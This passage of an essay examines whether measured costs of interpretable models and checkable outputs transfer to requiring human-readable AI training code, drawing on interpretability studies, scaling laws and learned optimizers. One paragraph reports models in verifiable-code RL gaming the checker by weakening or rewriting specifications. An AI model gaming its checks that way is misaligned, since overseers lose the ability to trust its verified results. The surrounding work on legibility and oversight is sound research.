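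The error of the model the algorithm picks has two parts. *Approximation error* is the lowest error that any model in the class can reach. *Estimation error* is the extra error from picking the model that best fits the sample, which may not be the best one for new cases. Restricting the class cannot lower approximation error and may raise it, but it often lowers estimation error because a smaller class has fewer ways to fit noise in the sample.

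Suppose the best readable model for the lender has an error of 12% and the best model of any kind has 10%. With 200 past loans, the unrestricted algorithm might produce a model with an error 6 points above its best, and the algorithm restricted to readable models might produce one 1 point above its best. The readable model would then have the lower error, 13% against 16%. If only the amount of data changes, to 200,000 loans, both algorithms get close to their best and the readable model's error is about 2 points higher.

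How much data is enough depends on how flexible the class is. One standard measure is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of cases that the class can label in every possible way. In the eight-kind example it is 8 for the full class and 3 for the one-fact rules. For a class of dimension $d$ and a sample of $m$ cases, the estimation error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of the order of

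$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

When $m$ is far larger than $d$ for the full class, there is almost no estimation error for simplicity to reduce. There is then a trade-off if and only if the best readable model is noticeably less accurate than the best model in the full class. With less data, restricting the choice to readable models could raise or lower accuracy.

Dziugaite and colleagues also describe an exception that favours the complicated model. If the best unrestricted model makes almost no errors, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $C/m$ instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $C$ measures the flexibility of the class and $m$ is the number of examples. Leaving out constants, a class with $C = 100$ and 10,000 examples would have an estimation error of about 1% instead of 10%. A readable class with a quarter of that flexibility but no near-perfect model would have an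 estimation error of about 5%. Simplicity may therefore lose its statistical advantage on problems where near-perfect answers are possible, and the Rashomon set is often small on those same problems.

Finding a readable model can also take more computation, which accuracy figures don't show. Many people would consider a rule of the form "reject if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" readable. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can reliably learn rules of this type if it has to write them in this form. An algorithm can learn the same predictions quickly if it may write them as a long list of conditions that must all hold, each of the form "A or C or E". The example rule becomes eight such conditions. In general, the algorithm has to consider every triple of facts and their opposites, which for 20 facts means $40^3 = 64{,}000$ candidates, and it also needs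 more examples than the short form would. The two versions give identical answers, so the formula above assigns the readable one zero cost and leaves out the computation needed to find it.

### What recent measurements found

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, measured that search cost in a large comparison of interpretable methods. They tested nine methods that predict quantities and seven that sort cases into two classes, with four methods appearing in both groups. They used 216 real datasets from a public collection, tuned each method separately for each dataset, and kept the models small. Ordinary decision trees, for instance, were limited to six questions in a row.

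On the 137 datasets where the task was to predict a quantity, the methods' scores differed clearly. The *explainable boosting machine* did best. It learns a curve for each column that shows how the prediction changes with that column's value, then adds up the curves and some terms for pairs of columns. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was not significantly worse. Plain linear models came near the bottom. On the 79 classification datasets, the boosting machine led slightly and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods were hard to tell apart. If half a dozen quite different methods score about the same, many different models must fit the data about equally well, which is the premise of the Rashomon argument.

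Another result in the comparison fits Dziugaite and colleagues' analysis. Symbolic regression did very well on small datasets but fell behind on large ones. More training time didn't help, and the formulas stayed short. Billa and colleagues suspect that the method's bias toward short formulas, which protects against error when there is little data, kept it from capturing finer patterns in the larger datasets.

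The main drawback that Billa and colleagues report is longer training, which they call an "interpretability tax". Ordinary decision-tree training adds one question at a time and never revisits earlier choices. A method called GOSDT instead searches for a provably optimal small tree. Its trees had fewer branches and were only slightly less accurate than ordinary ones, but they took roughly 100 times longer to train. The absolute time was still modest, since each final training run was capped at 300 seconds on one processor core. A hundredfold increase would be a much greater burden for a frontier training run.

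Every method in this study is interpretable to some degree, so the study can't show how much accuracy people lose by giving up opaque models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) compare interpretable and opaque models directly in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used ten models, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict who had ever had a heart attack from 442,067 people's answers to a US telephone health survey. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than to one who hasn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

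The explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430. CatBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.8439, and the best of the ten models, a large pretrained network, scored 0.8440. Before the study, the researchers had decided to treat any difference under 0.005 as unimportant, and by that standard the interpretable model was no worse than any of the others. It made predictions for about 88,000 people in a tenth of a second, while the pretrained network needed over 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

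The choice of input columns mattered much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported scores near 0.89, and all ten models reached that level when given two columns recording whether the person had already been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease and whether they had had a chest scan. Both can be consequences of the heart trouble the model is supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than fifty times the gap between the boosting machine and CatBoost.

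Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that a single cut-off score caught 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's. They reduced the gap to about one percentage point by editing the interpretable model's curves and adjusting its baseline for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women did roughly as well, and this method also works on an opaque model. The interpretable model's advantage here is that people can see which facts it combines with sex.

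This is good evidence that a model can be made interpretable without hurting its performance, but the conditions were favourable. The columns were answers to questions that people had designed to be meaningful, and even logistic regression scored 0.8405, which left little room for a more complicated model to improve. The standard for "interpretable" was also fairly loose. A reader can inspect the curve for each of the 37 facts, but nobody could keep the whole model in their head as they could the three rules that match COMPAS.

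### A transformer with almost no connections

A language model starts from text rather than meaningful columns, and a single word means little to a reader without the words around it. Rudin and colleagues point out that neural networks have an advantage on raw data like this, and that the definition of interpretability has to change for it. They cite image networks that show people some of their intermediate steps, though not the full calculation, without losing accuracy. Segerie and Gédéon aimed for a fuller account with their flower recogniser, which did lose accuracy.

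Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) attempted a nearly full account in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on Python code. In an ordinary transformer, almost every weight is non-zero, so each neuron (a unit that combines incoming numbers into one) affects many others. One explanation for why neurons are so hard to read is that the network represents many unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

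The researchers made this packing difficult. After each step of ordinary training, they kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They began with a full network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

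To find out whether this helped, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks. Each one presents a piece of code and two possible continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it to a fixed standard, roughly equivalent to giving the right continuation a probability of 86%. They froze everything else at its average value, so that it could no longer respond to the input. The part left active is called a *circuit*, and its size is the number of connections in it. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code. As a check, the researchers also disabled only the circuit and left the rest of the network running, and performance on the task collapsed.

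The circuit that closes a string has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text and takes a high average to mean that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average, and when they tested this, the complete model did start closing nested lists wrongly. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. This meets the strict test of understanding, which is whether a reader can predict the model's behaviour in untried cases.

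Gao and colleagues' approach took both researcher time and extra compute. Each of the three circuits they worked out by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had picked ones that looked simple. They estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute to train and run than ordinary models of comparable capability. This estimate holds capability fixed, so it is a true compute multiple, and by Leike's conversion it comes to a tax of 9,900% to 99,900%. A training run that would normally cost $1 million would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

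Some of this is a hardware problem. Modern AI chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for block multiplication can do about 16 times as many operations per second as all the others together. The training method also wastes computation, because many neurons stop doing anything and the program calculates updates for weights that it then sets back to zero. Gao and colleagues see plenty of room for improvement in both, but they argue that sparse networks of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones, because even a purpose-built chip would need extra space to route each weight separately. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

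The trade-off isn't fixed. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it became more capable and easier to read. They could not yet do this beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. It is also unclear how far small circuits would help with harder behaviour than closing brackets. The researchers expect the circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be enormous, and they accept that some of what such models do may have no simple description.

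They suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which a company keeps its ordinary model and trains a sparse one alongside it as an explanation. In early tests, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, transferred the change to the ordinary model, and saw its prediction shift as expected. Rudin's main objection to explaining black boxes applies here. A separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original.

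### How much of the network can people read?

A small circuit for one task does not explain what the rest of the network does. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) addressed this by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short programs to describe what those places had in common.

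To pass, a description had to account for most of the weight's effect without being so broad that it would fit anything. The researchers switched the weight off everywhere, then restored it only where the description applied, and measured how much of the lost performance they recovered. They then restored it only where the description did not apply, which should recover very little. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the description was that the current word is "import" or "from". Restoring the weight at those words recovered 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none.

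About 15% of the non-zero weights in that model had descriptions that passed reliably on fresh text. The figure was 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same design, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, which is also dense. So sparsity makes a large difference, but even at a compute multiple of 100 or more, about 85% of the non-zero weights had no short description that passed reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound because their descriptions could refer only to nearby words. On the other hand, a passing description covers when a weight matters, but not what it contributes to the calculation. The percentages also depend on which language model writes the descriptions, although the ranking of the four models doesn't.

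Even a readable circuit may leave out part of what the model does. Gao and colleagues say that their circuits don't meet the most demanding test of faithfulness, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant signals with values from other inputs instead of fixing them at their average. The problem also occurs in models that aren't sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that circuits in neural networks typically explain 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour they are meant to account for.

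*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (Oskin, 2026) reports a much smaller penalty for a different kind of legibility. Oskin rebuilt the units of a 125-million-parameter transformer so that each takes values between 0 and 1 and combines them as "A and B" or "A and not B". The design needs no extra parameters. Training then pushes the values towards 0 or 1, so a reader can treat each as a detector that is either on or off.

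At first this push ruined the model. For a value $v$ with mean $\mu$, the penalty was

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)] = \mu(1-\mu) - \operatorname{var}(v).$$

The penalty is zero both for a useful detector that is on for half of the inputs ($0.25 - 0.25$) and for a dead one that is always on ($0 - 0$). It therefore didn't favor useful detectors over dead ones, and the dead ones were easier for training to reach. Only 2% of the detectors in the feed-forward layers, which do much of a transformer's processing, were both decisive and responsive to the input. On one test, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 240, compared with 153 when Oskin left those layers unchanged. Adding a second penalty for detectors that never vary reduced perplexity to 144. After a further change, which let each unit mix in some conventional processing, 78% of the feed-forward detectors were decisive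 and responsive.

Oskin reports that the finished model's quality is on a par with a conventional model's, which would mean that making it legible sacrificed almost no quality. The result comes from one small-scale training run, and training becomes unstable once more than about half of the feed-forward units are purely logical. Oskin's standard for legibility is also much weaker than Gao and colleagues'. A detector counts as legible if it is usually close to 0 or 1 and changes with the input, whether or not anyone knows what it detects. Oskin could match the output of only 38.7% of the feed-forward units to a nameable category of words.

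A third approach, the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, replaces each weight with a curve that people can plot and perhaps turn into a formula. These networks currently cost more to train than standard ones, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the scale of a large language model.

### From nothing to a thousandfold

The cost of making a model interpretable therefore ranges from zero, or slightly below, to a factor of 1,000. Much of that range comes from differences between tasks. In the heart study, a sum of 37 curves with some pairwise terms captured nearly everything any model could find, so the extra complexity of an opaque model didn't help. Text prediction improves when a model learns an enormous number of context-dependent patterns, and a readable model has to represent them too or do without them.

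Much of the remaining variation in cost comes from what the reader demands of the model. Oskin and Gao et al. both worked with small transformers that predict the next piece of text, and their reported costs range from about zero to a thousandfold. Oskin wanted units that are clearly on or off. Gao et al. wanted circuits small enough for a person to trace from input to output, and got them for simple tasks. A cost figure for interpretability means little unless we also know what the reader could then do, such as name a unit, trace a calculation or predict a failure.

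## Do these costs carry over to training code?

The measurements so far run from no detectable loss to a thousandfold increase in computation. To use them as a guide to the cost of readable training code, someone has to reason roughly like this:

1. Requiring checkable answers or interpretable models lowered performance by the amounts that researchers measured.
2. An understanding requirement restricts the same thing, or something whose cost rises and falls with it.
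3. The circumstances that set the size of the cost, such as who the reader is and what the reader must decide, are similar for training code.
4. The measured amounts convert into a unit that makes sense for a training run.
5. So an understanding requirement would cost about as much.

The measurements are sound enough if people quote the whole range and not only the 20-point gap. The problem is the claim that readable code is the same sort of restriction.

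### A formula for the cost of readable code

Let $D$ be one of the tasks that a laboratory wants to train models for, including its data. A training program $p$ takes $D$ and returns a model $p(D)$, which gets a share $R_D(p(D))$ of new cases wrong. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for all the programs that finish within the laboratory's computing budget, and $\mathcal{P}_U$ for the ones that its reviewers understand. The performance part of the legibility tax on training code is then

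$$\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_U} \mathbb{E}_D\big[R_D(p(D))\big] \;-\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[R_D(p(D))\big],$$

the lowest average error that an understood program can reach minus the lowest that any program can reach. The model that comes out may be any neural network, however opaque. The formula for interpretable models had it the other way round: people had to be able to read the finished model, and it didn't matter how the laboratory had found it.

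Averaging over many tasks rules out a "training program" that contains the best model, written out in advance, and returns it without learning anything. Such a program could work on a single task. If the best model for that task were a five-line rule list, the program would be perfectly readable and the cost would be zero, although somebody would still have had to find the list.

The formula leaves out reviewers' pay and the delay before training starts, which *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* counts separately. It also has no counterpart in the existing theory. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the alignment tax mathematically, but in terms of the model's internal signals. Young assumes that a model represents safety and each of its capabilities as directions in the space of those signals. The tax rate for a capability is the squared cosine of the angle between its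 direction and the safety direction. The rate is 0.25 at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees, where training can improve safety without affecting the capability. Two pipelines that shift a model's signals in the same way have the same tax under this definition, even if only one of them has readable code.

### Two cases that separate the costs

A readable script can produce an opaque model. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, published by Garry's List, describes autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an AI agent edits a small training script and keeps the changes that help. The script, about 630 lines long, contains a complete GPT-style language model, the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) and the training loop. An engineer could read it in an afternoon and still not know how the trained model picks its next word.

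That doesn't prove that readable code works as well, because some unreadable script might train a better model. We can rule that out in an artificial case where each task has $2^{20}$ possible inputs, about a million, and a coin toss sets each input's correct label to 0 or 1. The training data include every input. A five-line program that copies the data into a table and looks up each answer makes no errors. No program can beat that, so requiring readable code loses no accuracy on these tasks.

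Now count a model as readable if it fits on one page of 3,000 characters. At 8 bits per character there are $2^{24{,}000}$ possible pages. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on runs of coin tosses, limits the chance that even one of them gets fewer than 41% of the labels wrong to

$$2^{24{,}000} \cdot e^{-2 \cdot 2^{20} \cdot 0.09^2} \approx e^{-351}.$$

The cost of an interpretable model is therefore at least 41 percentage points, on a task where readable code costs nothing.

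The reverse case has a readable model and an opaque training program. A lender knows 30 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, all independent and equally likely to be true or false. An applicant defaults exactly when an odd number of five particular facts are true, and the five differ from one lending task to the next. The best model is a five-line rule list that starts from "repays" and flips the prediction once for each of the five facts that is true. It makes no errors, so requiring an interpretable model does not reduce accuracy.

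Finding the five facts is the hard part, because there are 142,506 ways to choose five from 30, and any wrong choice predicts no better than a coin toss. Suppose the budget allows 1,000 tries, and the only program the reviewers understand tries the combinations one after another. It succeeds 0.7% of the time, and its average error is 49.6%. Suppose also that a *learned optimizer*, a neural network that does the work of a training algorithm, finds the right five every time, but nobody can explain how. Requiring readable code then raises the average error by almost 50 percentage points.

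The cost of legible outputs can be zero while the cost of legible training code is large, or the reverse, so measuring one puts no limit on the other. The two may still be correlated in practice, but showing that would require data about training code.

The cost in the lending case also depends on what the reviewers know. Someone who has studied linear algebra would see that each past loan gives one equation in arithmetic modulo 2, and that about 40 loans are almost always enough to solve for the five facts. If that person is on the team, a short program that the reviewers understand matches the learned optimizer, and the cost drops to zero even though the problem is the same.

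The learned optimizer arguably did no harm, since anyone can read the five lines it produced. A sensible rule might therefore exempt pipelines whose finished models people can read, though the exemption would almost never cover a language model.

Simpler training code can also produce less legible outputs, as in OpenAI's experiment with school maths. The model whose solutions became unintelligible was trained with a simple pipeline, in which a grader checked whether the final answer was right. To get checkable solutions, Kirchner and colleagues had to train a new verifier network in every round, run the prover in two roles, base the reward on the verifier's relative scores, and tune the mix of old and new solutions by hand. A code reviewer would probably have preferred the simpler pipeline, which also produced more accurate answers.

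### Who reads, how much, and to decide what

Even with different restrictions, the earlier figures might be roughly right for training code if the circumstances were similar. But the circumstances differ in several ways, some of which reduce the penalty for making code readable and some of which increase it.

The main reason to expect a lower cost from readable training code is that it doesn't restrict how the finished model reasons. Part of the 20-point loss probably came from making a model reason in text that a small verifier could follow, which a readable training script doesn't require. This advantage shrinks when the pipeline contains other models. The line `score = judge(solution)` is easy to read, but the judge may be a neural network with billions of weights. Reviewers then either have to understand the judge as well, which brings back the cost of interpretable models, or skip the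 part of the pipeline that determines what the new model learns.

Reviewers also have better conditions than the contractors who checked school maths in 45 seconds without a calculator. They are engineers who can take days and run the code. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), which studies how weak reviewers can check the work of strong coding agents, finds that reliable decisions about omissions need evidence backed by execution or another independent check. Its method assembles that evidence at review time without changing the coding agent, so the agent loses no ability. Making code checkable should therefore sacrifice less ability than the prover–verifier figures suggest. The extra time isn't always enough, though. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes how people now verify agents' work by tedious manual methods, and warns that unit tests, which check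 small pieces of a program, scale poorly as a substitute.

Training with a verifier model also optimises legibility for one fixed reader, whereas code reviewers disagree about what is readable. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three users criticise a program for different reasons. After a revision that meets all three objections, a fourth user still finds the program hard to read and asks for a formal description at the top. A rule that code must satisfy every reviewer would be harder to meet than a rule that it must satisfy one competent reader.

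Legibility takes more work in training code than in answers because there is more material. A maths solution has a few steps, while the autoresearch script has about 630 lines, which is small for a pipeline. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of lines, but the number of ways that lines can interfere with each other grows faster. A 630-line program has 198,135 pairs of lines. If its author divides it into 21 modules of 30 lines that interact only through clear interfaces, a reviewer has to consider 9,135 pairs of lines within modules and 210 pairs of modules. Code is still much easier to make legible than a model, since even a small transformer has millions of weights and no author who could have arranged them in modules.

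The school maths problems also came with an answer key, and the classifier studies had labelled cases, but a training pipeline has no equivalent for the questions that matter most. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that tools such as proof checkers can test whether a program has a stated property, but not whether that property is the one needed in the real world. A reviewer can state exactly what a data filter should keep, but nobody can yet express the requirement that the resulting model be honest in a form that a computer can check.

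*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), the closest work on code to prover–verifier training, trains models to write programs together with proofs that a checker can verify. If the specification isn't secure, a model can earn reward by changing it. The model can weaken the specification until it is trivially true, restrict the inputs to exclude the difficult ones, or insert an assumption that the checker accepts without proof. The remedy is an audit that works out the specification from the submitted program and requires it to match the original exactly. A whole training pipeline has no fixed original specification to compare against, so legibility is harder to achieve there than the maths results suggest.

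The largest difference that could raise the cost for training code is probably what the reader has to decide. A contractor judged one finished answer, whereas a pipeline reviewer has to predict what a procedure will do to a model over thousands of steps. In OpenAI's correctness-only run, the model's accuracy dropped sharply at about 8,000 steps because its solutions had grown to the maximum length. A reviewer could easily have found the grader and the length limit in the code, but not the model's habit of working each problem several ways, which made the solutions longer.

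The cost may depend more on how much prediction the rule requires than on anything else in this comparison. In the run that Garry's List describes, the autoresearch agent tried 83 changes and kept 15. One halved the amount of text that the model processes between updates, which the published annotation explains lets more updates fit into the run. Another raised a constant in the formula that encodes word positions from 10,000 to 50,000, with no reason given. That second change is easy to read, but a reviewer may know only that it improved the result. If that counts as understanding it, the rule adds no cost for changes like this. If the rule requires a theory of why a change works, reviewers would also have to reject many settings that people have long chosen by trial and error, and the cost would be far higher.

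### How much computation is 1% of loss?

The remaining premise is that the measured amounts convert into a unit that suits a training run. For language models that unit is usually computation, and the conversion goes through *loss*, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual formula for how loss falls as the amount of computation $C$ grows:

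$$L(C) = L_\infty + A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of computation gets below, and $A C^{-\alpha}$ is the *reducible loss*. If an understood pipeline has reducible loss that is higher by a fraction $\varepsilon$ at every budget, it needs enough extra computation to cancel that factor. The compute multiple is

$$\frac{C'}{C} = (1+\varepsilon)^{1/\alpha}.$$

With an exponent of 0.05 and a reducible loss 1% higher, this is $1.01^{20} \approx 1.22$, or 22% more computation. The 0.05 is only illustrative. Nearly all studies get about that exponent when they fit the *total* loss and assume no floor, according to a survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026). Exponents for the reducible loss are higher. The survey gives 0.154 for the 2022 Chinchilla study, and the researchers'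 own models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, gave 0.065 or 0.074 depending on how they counted computation.

| Exponent for reducible loss | Extra computation if reducible loss is 1% higher | If it is 5% higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (illustrative) | 22% | 165% |
| 0.065 (2026 fit, leaving out the word-embedding layers) | 17% | 112% |
| 0.074 (2026 fit, including them) | 14% | 93% |
| 0.154 (Chinchilla) | 7% | 37% |

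The exponent also depends on the floor researchers assume. Using the same training runs, Ferbach and colleagues got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074 by changing the highest floor they allowed. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) likewise finds that lowering the assumed floor reduces every exponent. With the floor almost removed, its exponent was 0.073 for text and 0.144 for a model that also handled images, so the resources needed for a given percentage improvement also depend on the kind of data.

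Much of this disagreement disappears if the floor and the exponent come from the same fit. In the fit with exponent 0.074, the floor is about 1.05 and the total loss is about 2.51 at 200 petaflop-hours, near the top of the range that the researchers tested. A 1% rise in total loss is then a 1.7% rise in reducible loss, and offsetting it takes about 26% more computation. The fit with no floor and an exponent of 0.048 gives 23%, so under either fit, offsetting a 1% rise in total loss takes roughly a quarter more computation for models of this size.

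For a $100 million run, a reducible loss 1% higher would cost $14 million at an exponent of 0.074 and $22 million at 0.05. Ten reviewers who spend three weeks on the pipeline would cost $300,000, assuming $10,000 each per week. At that scale, a company should worry much more about a slightly worse method than about the reviewers' pay, but for a $100,000 experiment the reviewers' pay is the bigger concern.

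All this assumes that the understood pipeline is worse by a constant percentage, but its loss could instead fall more slowly as computation grows. Suppose two pipelines have the same loss floor and perform equally at some small budget, but one has an exponent of 0.070 and the other 0.074. The slower one needs about 1.5 times as much computation to match the other at a thousand times that budget, and 2.2 times as much at a million times. A test on small models would miss most of that extra computation. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the power law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ between experimental regimes.

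The 20-point gap can't be converted this way because it is a difference in accuracy, not loss. The 100-to-1,000-fold figure for sparse transformers needs no conversion, but it applies to making the model readable, not its training code.

### The best case for borrowing the figures

A better argument for transfer is that code a language model writes for a training pipeline is one of the model's outputs, so findings about legible outputs ought to apply to it. Kirchner and colleagues clearly had code in mind. They illustrate the legibility problem with sorting code, and warn that a poorly aligned and superhumanly capable AI might sacrifice clarity for speed or brevity. They also want to extend their training method to coding, and describe it as fully general wherever there is a finite set of final answer labels.

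In a coding version of the maths experiment, a small model could read each program and judge whether it works, while tests supply the correct verdict. That seems feasible for sorting routines, and the coding model's loss in performance might well resemble the loss in maths. Verdicts on training pipelines take a lot of compute, because finding out whether a pipeline works means running it. Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 generated problems to their maths dataset. Labelling 100,000 pipelines at one hour each would take more than 11 years on a single graphics processor, and the labels would only show how well the pipelines work on small models. The coding model could also reason privately before it writes the code, which would remove one suspected cause of the performance loss in maths.

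Gao, He and colleagues are trying to make models' code more readable without a verifier. They collect a few dozen contrasting examples of, say, good and bad variable names, find the direction in the model's internal signals that separates them, and add it to those signals while the model writes. They do this for naming, for the number of comments and for the number of branches in the code, and they derive an upper limit on the harm to correctness. Earlier work they cite on this kind of steering found that the intended effect grows in proportion to the steering's strength, while the damage to other abilities grows with the square of that strength. If that holds for readability, weak steering would improve it with close to no damage. For example, if steering at some strength gained 10 units of readability and did 1 unit of damage, steering at three times that strength would gain 30 units and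 do 9 units of damage.

Such methods may not improve the qualities that reviewers need. Good names and plenty of comments wouldn't reveal that the filter in the arithmetic pipeline goes out of date as the model learns. *Back to the Future* (2026) develops readability measures partly to guide post-training and human auditing, and it calls the agreement between automated measures and human judgement an open challenge.

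### Is there a readable recipe among the good ones?

The Rashomon argument for classifiers might also work for training recipes, and there it points towards a low cost. The set to look at is

$$\Big\{\,p \in \mathcal{P} : \mathbb{E}_D\big[R_D(p(D))\big] \le \min_{p' \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_D\big[R_D(p'(D))\big] + \theta\,\Big\},$$

all the training programs whose average error is within $\theta$ of the best. Readable code costs at most $\theta$ exactly when this set contains a program that the reviewers understand. If thousands of quite different recipes train almost equally good models, it would be surprising if every one of them were incomprehensible.

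Some evidence suggests that good training recipes scale at similar rates. When Ferbach and colleagues fitted scaling curves for five optimizers, the exponents for large-scale behaviour were all between 0.029 and 0.030. Changing the optimizer shifted the curve up or down but barely changed its slope. These exponents are lower than the ones above because the fit used a second term for the steep improvement at small scale.

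But a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in computation. The best optimizer in that comparison saved up to 40% of computation by the researchers' measure, a compute multiple of 1.4. At an exponent of 0.074, that is a difference of only 2.5% in reducible loss. The optimizers therefore look nearly interchangeable on a plot of loss, even though one needs 1.4 times as much computation as another. Because loss falls slowly with computation, the set of good recipes looks large, but making up a recipe's small shortfall in loss takes a lot of extra computation. A laboratory that wants to use the Rashomon argument should therefore choose the compute multiple it will accept and calculate $\theta$ from that. If it will accept 10% more computation, the margin is about 0.7% of reducible loss.

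Ferbach and colleagues found that optimizers with similar results on small models can behave very differently on larger ones, so a readable recipe that is within the margin in a small test might fall outside it in the real run. All five optimizers are also short rules that people wrote. Their similar results suggest that a laboratory can choose freely among recipes of that kind, but don't show how much better a recipe might be if AI systems found it by search and nobody could explain it.

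### Rewriting code so that people can read it

Translation looks more promising for code than it did for maths solutions. In the design Kim and Lee tested, nothing guaranteed that the rewritten steps were the ones that had produced the answer. With code, the laboratory can discard the original and run the translation, so reviewers read the same code that trains the model. The two versions don't have to behave identically, as long as the readable one trains an equally good model.

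Training code also has a better cost structure, because Kim and Lee's translator has to run again for every answer, while a laboratory rewrites a pipeline once and may use it for months. Language models can already do this sort of rewriting, and *From Restructuring to Stabilization* (2026) reports a large experiment in which they repeatedly revise code for readability. It notes that traditional measures, such as branch counts, often miss the subjective side of readability, so a laboratory would still need human readers to judge whether a rewrite had helped.

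Translation fails, for example, when code is fast because of the way it's written. Programs that run directly on graphics processors, known as kernels, are often hard to read because they are written to suit the hardware. If a kernel takes up 40% of a run's time and the clear version is half as fast, the run takes 1.4 times as long. The laboratory could keep both versions, using the clear one as the specification and testing or proving that the fast one gives the same results. A single component can have a fixed specification like this, even though a whole pipeline lacks one. Requiring identical results may be too strict, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly, so someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

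Translation also helps little when learned weights determine most of what a pipeline does. A rewriting model can tidy the code around a learned optimizer or a neural reward model and name everything sensibly, but reviewers will know no more about what the network does.

Comments in a translated program raise the same problem that Kim and Lee had with prose, because the computer ignores them. A translator might write that the filter in the arithmetic pipeline "keeps problems at the edge of the model's ability", which sounds like a good reason to have it. If the pipeline measures success rates only once, the comment is true at first but becomes less accurate as training continues. Tests that compare the old and new code would still pass, since both versions keep the same problems. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check the comment itself, for instance by measuring the success rates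 again halfway through a run.

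## What has been measured when the training algorithm itself must be readable?

The neural network inside a learned optimizer stays opaque even when the code around it is readable. In *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022) replaced that network with a formula and compared how well the two trained the same models. Only the training rule had to be readable, and the trained models were opaque in both cases. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how much performance a training algorithm loses when it must be readable, but the models were tiny. Most of the evidence from larger systems comes from searches that did not compare a readable method with an unrestricted one.

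### Turning a learned optimizer into a formula

To adjust each weight, an optimizer uses the *gradient*, which measures how fast the error would rise if that weight increased. The simplest rule is gradient descent,

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\nabla f(x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the weight after $t$ steps, $\nabla f(x_t)$ is its gradient and $\alpha$ is a fixed step size. A learned optimizer replaces $\alpha\,\nabla f(x_t)$ with the output of a neural network that sees a history of gradients. Its developers train this network by running it on many practice tasks and adjusting it until the models' errors fall faster, a process called *meta-training*.

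*Symbolic distillation* means fitting a short formula to a neural network's behaviour so that the formula can replace the network. Zheng and colleagues first meta-trained a neural optimizer, then ran it and recorded its inputs, such as the gradients from the last 20 steps, along with the change it made to each weight. A search program then mutated a population of candidate formulas, built from a fixed list of operations, and kept the ones that best reproduced the recorded changes. They trained a network first because searching directly for a good formula becomes very inefficient when there are many symbols to choose from. Because the formula runs in the network's place, it can't misdescribe the calculation the computer performs, as Kim and Lee's translator could.

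One of the resulting formulas was

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\operatorname{asinh}(t)}\left(\operatorname{erfc}\Big(\sinh(\nabla f(x_t)) + \sum_{i=0}^{19} c_i \tanh(\nabla f(x_{t-i}))\Big) - 1\right).$$

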